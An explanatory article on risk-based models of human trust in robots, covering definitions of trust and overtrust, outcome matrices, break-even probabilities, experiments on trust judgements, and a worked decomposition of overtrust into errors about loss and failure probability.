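# Risk-based models of human trust in robots and the sources of overtrust

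## What do trust, risk and overtrust mean when the trusted party is a robot?

Overtrust in robots occurs when people depend on a robot more than is justified by its performance and the harm its failure could do. The study of overtrust in human–robot interaction has roots in earlier research on autopilots and factory automation. Since the early 2010s, the roboticists Alan Wagner, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and their colleagues have developed an account in which trusting a robot is a judgement of risk, based on how much a person could lose if the robot fails and how likely it is to fail. In this account, people overtrust a robot when they underestimate the risk and undertrust it when they overestimate the risk.

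Both mistakes have bad consequences. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the older research, collects cases of each. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

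Trusting a robot often means risking physical injury. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports a survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons, powered frames for children with mobility impairments. Most of the parents expected their children, whose average age was under nine, to use the device for running, jumping or climbing, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust the child to handle any risky situation.

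### The trust fall

Wagner and colleagues explain their account with the trust fall, a party game in which one player leans backward and another catches her. The player who leans is the trustor, the party who depends on another and stands to lose if the other fails, and the player behind her is the trustee. Leaning back is the trusting action because it exposes the trustor to a loss, whereas nothing the trustee does can hurt her if she stays upright.

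The risk of leaning back in a trust fall depends on the situation, the trustee and the trustor. The ground may be soft grass, or it may be rusty nails and broken glass. The catcher may look too weak for the job, or may be laughing and paying no attention. The player may have a bad back, which increases her loss if she falls, or may have been dropped by her last partner, which makes her think another fall more likely. These three sources of risk do not correspond one to one with the two quantities that make up a risk, the size of the loss and the chance of failure, because the trustor can affect both. In the equation that Wagner and colleagues use, she also has a tolerance for risk, and she compares the product of the loss and the chance of failure with it.

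She acts on her own estimate of all this, and she may not have noticed the glass or realised that she is free to refuse. Wagner and colleagues hold that a trustor must recognise an alternative before her choice counts as trust, but they concede that social pressure can make leaning back feel like the only option. An onlooker cannot tell a player who gives in to that pressure from one who trusts her partner.

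A robot that offers to lead someone out of a building has the same role as the catcher in a trust fall. The risk depends on whether there is a fire, just as the risk in the fall depends on whether the person would land on nails or grass. The robot must navigate well, as the catcher must have strong arms. But people have a lifetime's practice in judging whether another person looks strong and attentive, and very little in judging how good a robot's sensors are from its casing.

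### Willingness, attitude or belief

Researchers disagree about what trust is, and the definition affects what can go wrong with it. A lot of later work builds on a definition from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable, for them, means having something important to lose, and "making oneself vulnerable is taking risk". Being willing to be vulnerable involves no risk until the trustor acts on it. A supervisor may trust an employee for years, but she takes a risk only when she hands over an important account. The paper also distinguishes trust from perceived risk, which it defines as the trustor's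 beliefs about gains and losses that have nothing to do with this particular trustee. The trustor acts when her trust exceeds the perceived risk.

Lee and See, writing about machines, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or automation. They call trust an attitude because they follow the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Mayer's willingness is an intention in this scheme, one step after the attitude that Lee and See call trust.

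Wagner and colleagues instead define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act to mitigate the trustor's risk, in a situation where the trustor has put its outcomes at risk. The trustor may itself be a robot, deciding whether to depend on a person. Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, had already defined trust in terms of risk. The group replaced vulnerability with risk because they wanted a definition that a programmer could put into a robot, and they call risk "a more precisely and computationally defined concept". They chose belief for similar reasons. In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, beliefs are the evidence for a probability distribution over another party's possible actions. In artificial intelligence, a belief is a piece of represented knowledge that can count for or against a course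 of action.

The risk-based rule departs from Mayer's more than Wagner and colleagues suggest when they call the change minor. Mayer's rule for action compares a willingness with a risk, and nobody has a common unit for the two. The risk-based rule compares the risk that the trustor estimates with the most risk she will accept, so both are amounts of risk. We can then ask how far her estimate is from the true risk and which part of the estimate caused the error. The whole analysis of overtrust depends on this question.

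The older definitions were perhaps closer to this than their wording suggests. In another classic definition, Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998) describe trust as an intention to accept vulnerability based on an expectation. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, a study of how trustors search for information, divides this definition into two judgements. Vulnerability is the possibility of a bad outcome, and the expectation is the belief that the bad outcome can be avoided. These judgements resemble loss and probability, but without numbers. According to earlier work that the study cites, trustors give more care to the first, looking mainly at what they themselves stand to gain or lose and neglecting the trustee's incentives to honour or betray their trust.

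Some sociologists would say that none of these definitions captures trust when the trustee is a robot. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) set out the case in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* Trust between people is a mutual commitment that gives the trustee discretion, creates obligations each side can hold the other to, and leaves room for betrayal, which the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes from mere disappointment. A robot can disappoint people because it malfunctions or because someone overestimated it, but it cannot betray them. A sociologist could conclude that roboticists who say they study trust are really studying how people depend on a tool. Wacquez and colleagues go on to propose a broader sense of trust, as a practical and mostly unreflective way of engaging with the world, that could cover machines.

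Mayer's definition raises a version of this worry. It covers only a trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants crops is not trusting the weather. Whether a person can trust a robot in this sense therefore depends on whether she sees it as acting with volition, as an employee does. This matters less for the risk-based account, because a person can misjudge the chance that a machine will fail, and what she would lose if it did, whatever we call her state of mind.

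### Reliance and calibration

Reliance is the observable act of depending on a robot, and it is poor evidence of what the person believes. Lee and See point out that operators who trust an automated system may still leave it off because they lack the time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. People may also rely on someone they distrust. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 review by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites an experiment by Maha Salem and co-workers in which a robot that had behaved erratically asked people to do odd things, some of which damaged property or leaked information. The erratic behaviour lowered people's view of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but had no effect on their willingness to do as it asked.

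Overtrust is an error in estimating risk, and reliance is only one possible result. A person who follows a bad robot has therefore not necessarily overtrusted it. She may know exactly how bad it is but have nothing better to follow, or she may tolerate a great deal of risk. Someone can also think far too highly of self-driving cars without ever getting into one.

Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capability calibration. They plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead people to use a system where they should not. Points below it represent what they call distrust and others call undertrust, which can lead people to leave a good system unused. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems, and specificity,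 which is whether trust follows the function in use and the moment. For example, a driver whose trust is specific might trust a car's automation on a clear motorway and withdraw that trust in snow.

This is calibration to capability, which differs from calibration to risk. Suppose a guide robot takes a wrong turn on 2% of its trips. Over a thousand museum visits, it misdirects twenty people, who each lose about two minutes. Over a thousand evacuations from burning buildings, it misdirects just as many. A visitor who believes the robot errs 2% of the time is on Lee and See's diagonal in both buildings. But if she mistakes the fire alarm for a drill, she badly underestimates the harm a wrong turn could do her, and on the risk-based account she overtrusts the robot even though she knows its error rate. A museum visitor who thinks the robot never errs overtrusts it on either account, but the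 risk he has missed is an average delay of only 2.4 seconds per visit.

Lee and See take circumstances into account, since their definition of trust includes vulnerability, and specificity lets trust change with the setting. In their graph, however, a setting matters only through its effect on the machine's capability. Snow matters, for example, because it impairs the sensors. A fire that didn't affect the robot's navigation would not change the person's position on the graph, even though it greatly affects whether she should follow the robot. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, a paper from a 2017 conference on human factors in robotics, fills this gap by defining overtrust as a calibration of trust that does not match the true risk of a situation, a trustee or both. Read literally, this definition also covers undertrust, so it should specify that the person's estimate of the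 risk is below the true risk.

### How the idea reached robots

The concept of overtrust has roots in both automation research and management research. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust in automation to the 1980s, and in particular to Bonnie Muir's work. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the failures that result from poorly calibrated trust misuse and disuse. In management research, *The structure of optimal trust* (Wicks, Berman and Jones, 1999) argued that trust is a conditional good and that managers should aim for a fitting mixture of trust and distrust, whereas many in the field had treated trust as something a firm could hardly have too much of. Lee and See drew on both literatures, citing Muir on calibration and Wicks and colleagues on the value of appropriate trust between people.

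In management research, a year after their review and following several corporate scandals, *The perils of Pollyanna* defined "over-trust" as trust beyond what the conditions warrant. It traced the causes to the trustee, the trustor and the situation, the same three categories that Wagner and colleagues later used for robots. It also listed consequences of over-trust, which include judging the trustee leniently, being slow to notice exploitation, and taking larger risks. These apply fairly well to robots, except that exploitation requires a motive and so fits a robot badly.

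Aroyo and colleagues date the concept of overtrust in automation to the end of the 1990s and say that researchers on human–robot interaction had only recently turned to it, with experiments such as one in which people followed a faulty robot during a staged emergency. They distinguish overtrust, in which a person actively credits a system with more ability than it has, from complacency, in which a person stops watching a system that needs watching. Aroyo and colleagues also quote the risk-based definition, on which a person underestimates the chance of failure, the loss it would cause, or both. Yet the participants in the workshop behind their review, held online in 2020 with about 25 people, could not agree on necessary and sufficient conditions for the term. They did agree that overtrust involves expecting more of the robot than it can do, which again defines it by comparing trust with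 capability.

The definition of overtrust is still unsettled, and some current work measures it without either yardstick. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and biometric payment, asking them to fill in a standard questionnaire and describe their trust in words. They propose that trust should be moderate to high, and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. This is reasonable as a warning sign, and they stress that scores need interpreting in context. But complete trust in a pocket calculator is justified, and even moderate trust in a robot is a serious mistake if it fails half the time and its failures can kill.

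## How is a decision to trust a robot written as a risk equation?

We need to express a risk as a number to say that someone has underestimated it. Wagner and colleagues calculate this number from an outcome matrix, a table that shows each combination of the trustor's and trustee's choices and its value to each of them.

### The outcome matrix

Suppose a person has to cross an unfamiliar building and a robot offers to guide her. She can follow it or find her own way, and the robot can perform or fail. The table shows what each combination is worth to her.

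| | Robot performs | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the robot | 100 | 0 |
| She finds her own way | 80 | 80 |

*Developing Robots that Recognize when they are being Trusted* (Wagner, 2012) defines each value as reward minus cost and gives it no unit. The 100 is everything a quick arrival is worth to her minus the trip's cost to her, so delay, injury and embarrassment all have to go on one scale. That is a strong assumption, though common in theories of choice.

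Game theorists use such tables to work out what rational players would do, and social psychologists use them to describe how two people's behaviour affects each other. Wagner and Arkin kept the table but dropped game theory's assumptions that players know the whole game and maximise their own outcomes. This was necessary because a trustor may be mistaken about any number in her matrix.

A full matrix also contains the robot's outcomes, but we can work out the trustor's risk without them. Robinette, Wagner and Howard leave them blank in their matrix for a person escaping a fire, in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* (2013). The evacuee gets 0 if she follows the robot and it leads her out, −5 if she ignores it and searches for the exit herself, and −20 if she follows it and it leaves her in danger. The robot's "choices" in this matrix stand for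 results rather than intentions, so if the robot tries to reach the exit and gets lost, then from the evacuee's side it has chosen to guide her badly. Her outcome is the same whether the bad guidance comes from a broken sensor or a malicious programmer.

The order of moves also matters, because the trustor has to choose without knowing what the trustee will do. If she could watch the robot reach the exit before deciding whether to follow, she would risk nothing. When she moves first, Wagner and colleagues use the probability that the trustee fails given that she has trusted it, which can differ from its general failure rate. For example, an exoskeleton might walk perfectly when empty but stumble under a child's weight, so the relevant probability for the child is that it stumbles while she is wearing it.

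### Loss, risk and tolerance

Let G be the trustor's outcome if she trusts the robot and it performs, B her outcome if she trusts it and it fails, and S her outcome if she does not trust it. In the example, G is 100, B is 0 and S is 80.

The loss is the difference that the robot's failure makes once she has chosen to follow it:

L = G − B = 100 − 0 = 100

The risk is this loss multiplied by the failure probability p. Suppose the robot fails on 30% of such trips:

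R = L × p = 100 × 0.30 = 30

Her expected outcome, the average over many such trips, is 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70, which equals G − R. The risk is therefore the amount by which the chance of failure lowers her expected outcome below what she would get with a perfect robot.

Robots can fail in more than one way, so Wagner and colleagues write the risk as a sum, R = Σ L × p, with one term for each kind of failure. A second robot, for example, might also fail on 30% of its trips. On 25% of trips it takes a long detour that leaves the person with 60, a loss of 40, and on 5% it strands her with nothing, a loss of 100. Its risk is 40 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.05 = 15, half that of the first robot, even though both fail equally often.

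The trustor then compares R with θ, the most risk she will accept. She follows the robot if R is below θ and declines if R is above it. Wagner and colleagues call θ the trustor's "risk-aversion", which is confusing because a more risk-averse person would have a lower θ. They do not say whether trust requires R to be above or below θ, but they expect people to refuse a robot whose risk is too high, so θ must be an upper limit. They also say that θ depends on the type of risk and the moment. For example, a wealthy person may gamble freely with money but avoid emotional risk.

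### The break-even probability

This calculation doesn't use the value of finding her own way, 80. The risk equation has a term for what she could lose by trusting the robot, but not for what she could gain.

To bring the gain in, we can ask when following the robot is worth more on average than going alone. With failure probability p, following gives her 100 × (1 − p), and going alone gives her 80. The two are equal when p is 0.20. Below that she does better with the robot, and above it she does better without. In general, trusting pays on average when

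p < (G − S) / (G − B)

The numerator is the benefit of trusting a robot that performs, and the denominator is the loss L. At a failure probability of 0.30, the first robot is well past the break-even point, since she can expect 70 with it and 80 without it. A person with a θ of 40 would follow it anyway and do worse by 10 on an average trip. The second robot also fails 30% of the time, but its failures are milder, so she can expect 85 with it and should follow it. With several kinds of failure there is no single break-even probability, and it is easier to compare the risk with the benefit. Trusting the robot is the better choice when R is less than G − S, which is 20 here.

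Now suppose smoke fills the building, so that finding her own way is worth only 50, and assume for simplicity that the values for following the robot stay the same. The risk of following the first robot is still 30, so a person whose θ is 25 still declines, even though she is now choosing 50 over an expected 70. In *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies* (2014), Robinette, Wagner and Howard expect danger in the surroundings to make people more willing to follow a robot. The risk equation gives that result only if θ rises with the danger.

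For someone who cares only about averages, θ should equal G − S, which would be 20 before the smoke and 50 after it. Wagner and colleagues can account for this change because they let θ vary over time, but θ then measures a person's alternatives as well as her temperament. Two people with the same temperament would have different values of θ if only one of them knew the building. The 2014 paper instead proposes separate matrices for the danger of the situation, the robot's appearance and the robot's behaviour, which the robot would combine in a weighted sum to predict whether a victim will accept its help. The weights would come from internet surveys, and the paper gives no values for them.

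The break-even rule is older than the work on robots. Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treats placing trust as placing a bet. His main example is a London merchant bank that advanced £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner on the basis of a phone call. Under his rule, a risk-neutral trustor should accept if the odds that the trustee is trustworthy exceed the ratio of the potential loss to the potential gain. Coleman measures the loss from where the trustor would be without trusting, so the loss in the building example is 80, not the 100 used by Wagner and colleagues. Since the trustor stands to gain 20, she needs odds better than 4 to 1. The odds that the first robot is trustworthy are only 7 to 3, so she should decline, as before.

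In the late 1990s the social scientists Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren turned the rule into an index of risk, (S − B) / (G − B), which is 0.80 in the example. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains that the index is the chance of success at which a risk-neutral person is indifferent between trusting and not trusting. It equals one minus the break-even failure probability. The name can be confusing because this "risk" depends only on the payoffs. If the payoffs are the same, a robot that almost never fails has the same index as one that almost always fails, although their risks in Wagner's sense are very different.

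People respond to the index when they play for money. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, 57 trustors each played 24 games with different payoffs, and the share who trusted fell steeply as the index rose, with a correlation of −0.91 across the games. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people may also want better odds than the payoffs alone require. With their payoffs, a risk-neutral player needed a chance of success of only about 0.29. Participants demanded 0.32 on average when a lottery decided the outcome for them and a passive partner, and 0.54 when the partner decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to people's dislike of being betrayed, which lowers B below its value in money. This dislike should presumably be weak if people see a robot as a device.

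James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, points out that Snijders and Keren's threshold is Coleman's rule with the payoffs written out, and objects that both rules take the probability as given without explaining how a trustor arrives at it. Wagner and colleagues partly answer this objection by having the trustor build a model of the trustee from past dealings or, if there have been none, from the category the trustee seems to belong to, much as someone might judge a stranger by a uniform.

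### When a situation calls for trust

Many matrices involve no trust. If the two rows of the table were identical, for example, it would make no difference whether the person followed the robot. Wagner and colleagues therefore set conditions that a situation must meet to count as one of trust. They assume that the trustor acts without knowing what the trustee will do. Below, S₁ is the trustor's outcome from going alone if the robot would have performed, and S₂ is her outcome if it would have failed.

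1. **Dependence:** G − B > ε1. If she trusts the robot, her outcome depends on what it does, by enough to matter.
2. **A safe alternative:** |S₁ − S₂| < ε2. If she does not trust it, what it does makes almost no difference to her.
3. **Ordering:** G > S > B, for both values of S. She does best if she trusts the robot and it performs, and worst if she trusts it and it fails.
4. **Belief:** 1 − p > k. She thinks the robot is likely enough to perform.

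The constant ε1 is the smallest loss that would influence her decision, and ε2 is the largest variation she would still regard as free of risk. The formula for the safe alternative should compare the two outcomes of not trusting, as the accompanying text and the worked example from 2011 show, but the version printed in 2018 compares trusting with not trusting. Earlier papers count the conditions differently. Wagner and Arkin list the order of moves as a fifth condition, and the 2013 paper on evacuation has four because it includes the order of moves and omits belief.

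The guide robot meets the three conditions on payoffs, since the loss is 100, her outcome alone is 80 whatever the robot does, and 100 > 80 > 0. Whether it meets the belief condition depends on k, which Wagner and colleagues describe only as "sufficiently large". Under the break-even rule, a risk-neutral trustor should set k to Snijders and Keren's index, which is 0.80 here, so a robot that performs 70% of the time does not meet the condition. Because k depends on the payoffs, a trustor who used the same k everywhere would be too cautious when the benefit is large and too bold when it is small.

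The ordering condition covers some cases that the risk equation misses. Robinette and colleagues describe evacuees who will not leave a burning building until they have found their family. Such a person may refuse to follow a robot even if she thinks it is perfectly reliable. For example, a parent might value leaving without her child at −100 if the robot gets her out and −110 if it does not, and staying to search at −40. A failure by the robot would lose her only 10, so the risk can never exceed 10. By the risk equation alone, she would probably follow. The ordering condition is not met, however, because following the robot leaves her worse off than staying, even if it gets her out. But this condition checks only whether trusting has some benefit, not whether the benefit is large enough to justify the risk.

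Wagner and Arkin turned the order of moves and the three payoff conditions into a yes-or-no test that a robot can run on a matrix. They tried it on five standard situations from social psychology, with ε1 and ε2 both set arbitrarily at 6. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The test found that this situation did not require trust, because the outcome for a player who refuses to cooperate still depends heavily on what the other does. Under the stated conditions, changing the numbers would not reverse this result, although Wagner and Arkin regarded the case as borderline and thought that slightly different numbers would. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates, so cooperation that the partner honours is never the best outcome, and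 the ordering condition fails whatever the constants.

The same exercise led Wagner and Arkin to identify forced trust, where every available action leaves the trustor at the trustee's mercy. It does not meet the conditions for trust because the trustor has no safe alternative, but they suggested that it might be a separate type of trust.

Wagner later had a small humanoid robot, a Nao, use the test in an investment game. The robot invested up to four chips, the chips tripled in value, and a human partner returned as many as he liked. At one point the partner returned everything, which would benefit him only if the robot then invested more. Without the test, the robot missed this signal, the partner retaliated, and play settled at 4 chips a round for the robot and 2 for the partner. With the test, the robot detected that the partner had put himself at risk and began to weigh his outcomes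 equally with its own. It raised its investment, and each then earned 6. The experimenter played every partner himself, in different costumes and following a fixed script, and ran each condition once. The game shows that a robot can use the test, but it does not provide evidence about how people trust.

### Do people see trust in the same situations?

In *Towards Robots that Trust* (2015), Wagner and Robinette recruited 128 people online. Each person read twelve short stories about two characters, Alice and Bob, in which one had to decide whether to invest with the other, follow the other's directions or hire the other. Each story gave the payoff for every combination of choices and ended with a decision, and the reader judged whether that decision indicated trust. In pilot versions, words such as "invest" and "follow" led some readers to see trust regardless of the payoffs, so the final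 stories used vaguer wording, such as performing "an action".

The readers' answers matched the conditions fairly well. The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that reaches 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.592. Readers agreed with the conditions in 93% of answers about stories that met them and 66% of answers about stories that did not. The 2018 article repeats these figures but gives the total as 1,920 answers, where the 2015 paper has 1,536. The smaller number must be right, because it equals 128 readers times twelve stories, matches the sum of the 640 and 896 answers that both papers report for the two groups, and reproduces the phi coefficient.

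The 66% is an average over very different kinds of story.

| Payoffs in the story | Answers that agreed with the conditions |
|---|---|
| Conditions for trust met | 92.8% |
| All outcomes equal | 83.3% |
| Only the trustor's choice matters, and the trusting action pays more | 78.1% |
| Only the trustor's choice matters, and the untrusting action pays more | 63.3% |
| Only the trustee's choice matters, and good performance pays more | 35.9% |
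| Only the trustee's choice matters, and poor performance pays more | 69.5% |
| The trustor gains most by trusting someone who performs poorly | 62.0% |

People nearly always call a situation trust when the conditions hold, but they often do so when the conditions fail as well. The clearest case is a trustor who has no control over the result and does well if the trustee performs well. Almost two-thirds of the answers called this trust. One reader explained, "She is relying on Bob to perform well, whether she performs or not." Wagner and Arkin had treated this forced trust as a separate case, but most readers did not. A passenger in a driverless car that is already moving is in much the same position, and it would be odd to say that her situation has nothing to do with trust.

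The 2018 article understates this disagreement by reporting 66% agreement for the stories in which only the trustee's choice matters. Agreement on those stories was about 53%, and the 66% figure covers every story that failed the conditions.

Some of the other disagreement probably comes from the stories. Readers had trouble imagining how a trustee could perform poorly and leave the trustor better off, and Wagner and Robinette found that the readers invented reasons to explain it. One reader decided that Bob would "rather take the time to correctly finish something" than finish it fast.

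Because these readers were judging other people's decisions, Wagner and Robinette ran a second experiment in which 120 people had to escape a simulated maze and could choose a robot as a guide. In one version, walls hid the exit, and participants saw examples in which people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad robot typically did not, and about half of those without a robot survived. In the other version, the exit was straight ahead and people typically survived whatever they chose. The conditions counted as met only for participants who faced the hidden exit and used the robot. Of these, 74% said they trusted it, compared with 33% of everyone else (phi coefficient 0.406).

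That comparison overstates the support for the conditions. "Everyone else" includes people who faced the hidden exit and turned the robot down, and they unsurprisingly reported less trust than people who had accepted it. The participants who could see the exit provide better evidence. Just over 40 of them used the robot although it could not help them. Nine people said they trusted a robot that had driven away from a visible exit and then stopped. Wagner and Robinette suspect that some participants gave the answer they thought was socially desirable.

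## How does the equation split overtrust into parts?

A trustor who underestimates the risk must be underestimating the loss, the failure probability, or both. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* used the risk equation this way in 2017 to break overtrust into parts and investigate what influences it. The risk-based definition from Wagner's group, which Aroyo and colleagues quote, has the same two parts.

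The group divides overtrust differently in *Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots* (Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, 2018). There, a person overtrusts a robot if she accepts a risk because she believes the robot can do something it cannot, or accepts too much risk because she expects the robot to mitigate it. The first clause covers a parent who lets a child climb stairs in an exoskeleton that cannot climb. She estimates the probability of failure as near 0 when it is near 1. The second clause is broader, since a parent might expect the exoskeleton to prevent a fall, which is a belief about probability, or to soften one, which is a belief about loss. But neither clause covers a parent who knows what the device can do and how often it fails, and doesn't realise that a fall could break the child's hip. The definition based on probability and loss covers her case, because she underestimates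 the loss.

The group's work also distinguishes misjudging the robot, meaning its abilities or intentions, from misjudging the risk in the scenario. Either mistake can distort the estimated failure probability or the estimated loss, so the two kinds of mistake do not correspond one-to-one to the two numbers.

| | Loss too low | Failure probability too low |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the robot | She thinks an exoskeleton that loses power will lower the child gently. | She thinks the exoskeleton can climb stairs. |
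| Misjudging the scenario | She takes a fire alarm for a drill. | She does not realise that smoke will blind the robot's cameras. |

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists reliability and safety limits among the things users need to infer correctly about a robot. Reliability concerns how likely the robot is to fail, while its safety limits partly determine how much harm a failure does.

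### The gap in three terms

Ordinary algebra on the risk equation shows how much each mistake contributes. Let L and p be the actual loss and failure probability, and let Lₑ and pₑ be the values the trustor believes. The gap between the actual and the estimated risk is

Gap = L × p − Lₑ × pₑ

The first guide robot fails on 30% of trips, and each failure causes the person a loss of 100. Suppose she believes that it fails on 5% of trips and that a failure would only mean a detour, a loss of 40. The actual risk is 100 × 0.30 = 30, her estimate is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the gap is 28.

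Her error about the loss is 60 and her error about the probability is 0.25. If we write each actual value as her estimate plus her error and multiply out, the gap becomes a sum of three terms:

Gap = (L − Lₑ) × pₑ + (p − pₑ) × Lₑ + (L − Lₑ) × (p − pₑ)

28 = 60 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 40 + 60 × 0.25 = 3 + 10 + 15

For example, over a hundred trips the robot fails 30 times, but she expects only 5 failures. Each of those 5 costs 60 more than she thinks, which adds 300 over the hundred trips, or 3 per trip. She doesn't expect the other 25. At the 40 she thinks each failure costs, they add 1,000, or 10 per trip. Each also costs 60 more than she thinks, which adds another 1,500, or 15 per trip.

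We can also draw a risk as a rectangle, with the loss as its width and the probability as its height. Her estimate is then a small rectangle in one corner of the actual risk. Correcting only the loss adds a strip of area 3 along one side, and correcting only the probability adds a strip of area 10 along the other. The remaining area of 15 is in the opposite corner, and her estimate covers it only when she corrects both numbers.

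The joint term is more than half of the gap here because both of her errors are large. If each estimate were only 10% too low, at 90 and 0.27, the estimated risk would be 24.3 and the gap 5.7. The first two terms would be 2.7 each and the joint term 0.3. So adding up the two separate errors gives nearly the whole gap when a person is slightly wrong about both numbers, but leaves out most of it when the person is badly wrong about both.

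### Sharing out the joint term

The joint term can't be assigned to either error alone, because it would vanish if she got either number right. The share of the overtrust that each error seems to cause therefore depends on which one is corrected first. If she learns the true loss first, her estimate rises from 2 to 5, and learning the true probability then raises it to 30. The loss seems to account for 3 of the gap and the probability for 25. If she learns the true probability first, her estimate rises from 2 to 12 and then to 30, so the probability seems to account for 10 and the loss for 18.

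One solution is to split the joint term evenly, which assigns 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 to the loss and 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 to the probability. These shares are also the averages over the two orders of correction. Game theorists use the same averaging, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among partners.

Another advantage of the even split is that reversing the mistake changes the sign of each share but not its size. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* describes the gap between what people expect of a robot and what it can do as one that "fails in both directions". Suppose the actual loss were 40 and its probability 0.05, but she believed they were 100 and 0.30. She would undertrust the robot, and the gap in the equation would be −28. The loss term would be −18, the probability term −25 and the joint term +15. The joint term is now positive because the first two terms both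 subtract the same corner of the larger rectangle, so it has to be added back once. With the joint term split evenly, the shares are −10.5 for the loss and −17.5 for the probability, the same sizes as before.

The other solution is to divide the actual risk by the estimated risk instead of subtracting:

(L × p) / (Lₑ × pₑ) = (L / Lₑ) × (p / pₑ)

30 / 2 = 2.5 × 6 = 15

The actual risk is 15 times her estimate because the loss is 2.5 times what she thinks and the probability is 6 times what she thinks, with no joint term left over. The ratio also doesn't depend on the unit we use to value outcomes, which is helpful when there is no natural unit.

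But the ratio doesn't show how large the stakes are. If a wrong turn in a museum is a loss of 0.10 to a visitor and she thinks it is 0.04, the same probabilities give the same ratio of 15, although the gap is only 0.028. The ratio is also undefined if she thinks that the robot cannot fail. And it depends on whether we count failures or successes. She believes the robot fails 5% of the time when it really fails 30% of the time, which is a sixfold error. If we count successes instead, the true rate of 70% is about three-quarters of the 95% she believes, which sounds much milder. The difference is 0.25 either way. The gap is the better measure for deciding how urgently to correct someone, and the ratio is more useful for finding which of their beliefs is least accurate.

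Both forms treat failure as a single event with one loss. The second guide robot can fail in two ways: it takes a detour on 25% of trips, at a loss of 40, and strands the person on 5%, at a loss of 100. Its risk is 15. A person who is right about detours but never thinks of being stranded estimates a risk of 10. Her only mistake is overlooking one kind of failure, but if we lump the two kinds together, she seems to have made two mistakes: she believes that 25% of trips fail when 30% do, and that the average loss per failure is 40 when it is 50. The formula then divides the gap of 5 into 2.5 for the loss, 2 for the probability and 0.5 for the joint term.

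If we treat each kind of failure separately, the whole gap of 5 comes from being stranded. If she knows how bad being stranded would be but thinks it cannot happen, the gap is entirely an error in probability. If the possibility has never occurred to her, we might put both of her estimates at zero, and then the whole gap is joint. Wagner and colleagues note that people may not recognise all the risks of a decision, so this case is probably not rare. Such a person needs to be told that the robot sometimes leaves people behind, because telling her that her estimate of the failure rate is five points too low would not help her much.

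### When overtrust changes the choice

Whether the gap changes her decision depends on her risk tolerance θ. With a tolerance of 10, she follows the first robot because she thinks the risk is 2. If she learns the true failure probability, her estimate rises to 40 × 0.30 = 12 and she declines. If she learns only the true loss, her estimate rises to 100 × 0.05 = 5 and she still follows the robot.

This doesn't show that probability matters more than loss in general. With the same two mistakes, people with different tolerances need different information.

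| Her tolerance θ | What she does now | What would make her decline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Declines | Nothing further |
| 2 to 5 | Follows | Either correction |
| 5 to 12 | Follows | The true probability |
| 12 to 30 | Follows | Both corrections together |
| Above 30 | Follows | Neither, since she accepts the actual risk |

The person in the fourth row cares only about averages, and her tolerance in this building is 20. Neither a notice giving the robot's failure rate nor a lecture on the dangers of getting lost would change her mind on its own, but the two together would. An experimenter who tested each separately might conclude that information has no effect on people who overtrust robots.

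Overtrust changes a choice only when the tolerance lies between the estimated and the actual risk. In the first and last rows of the table, she underestimates the risk by 28, as in the others, but she would make the same choice if she knew the actual risk. Some definitions of overtrust cover only the middle rows. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) adopts one from Toshiyuki Inagaki, a researcher on automation, who defines overtrust as judging something trustworthy when it is not. By this definition, a driver overtrusts her car's automation if she trusts it and it cannot handle the driving task. If "trustworthy" means that the risk is tolerable, the definition requires the estimated risk to be below the tolerance and the actual risk to be above it. A person who overestimates a robot but would use it even if she knew the actual risk does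 not overtrust it in this sense.

The narrower definition is convenient for researchers because they can observe people's choices but not their beliefs. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a test of this kind by Okamura, which he applied to people working with an AI system to recognise images in a drone simulator. The test uses a person's choices to infer how her estimate of the AI's probability of success compares with the true probability. According to the paper, such a test can detect overtrust only after a sequence of choices has revealed it. Researchers who observe only choices will therefore miss a mistaken belief that has not yet affected what a person does.

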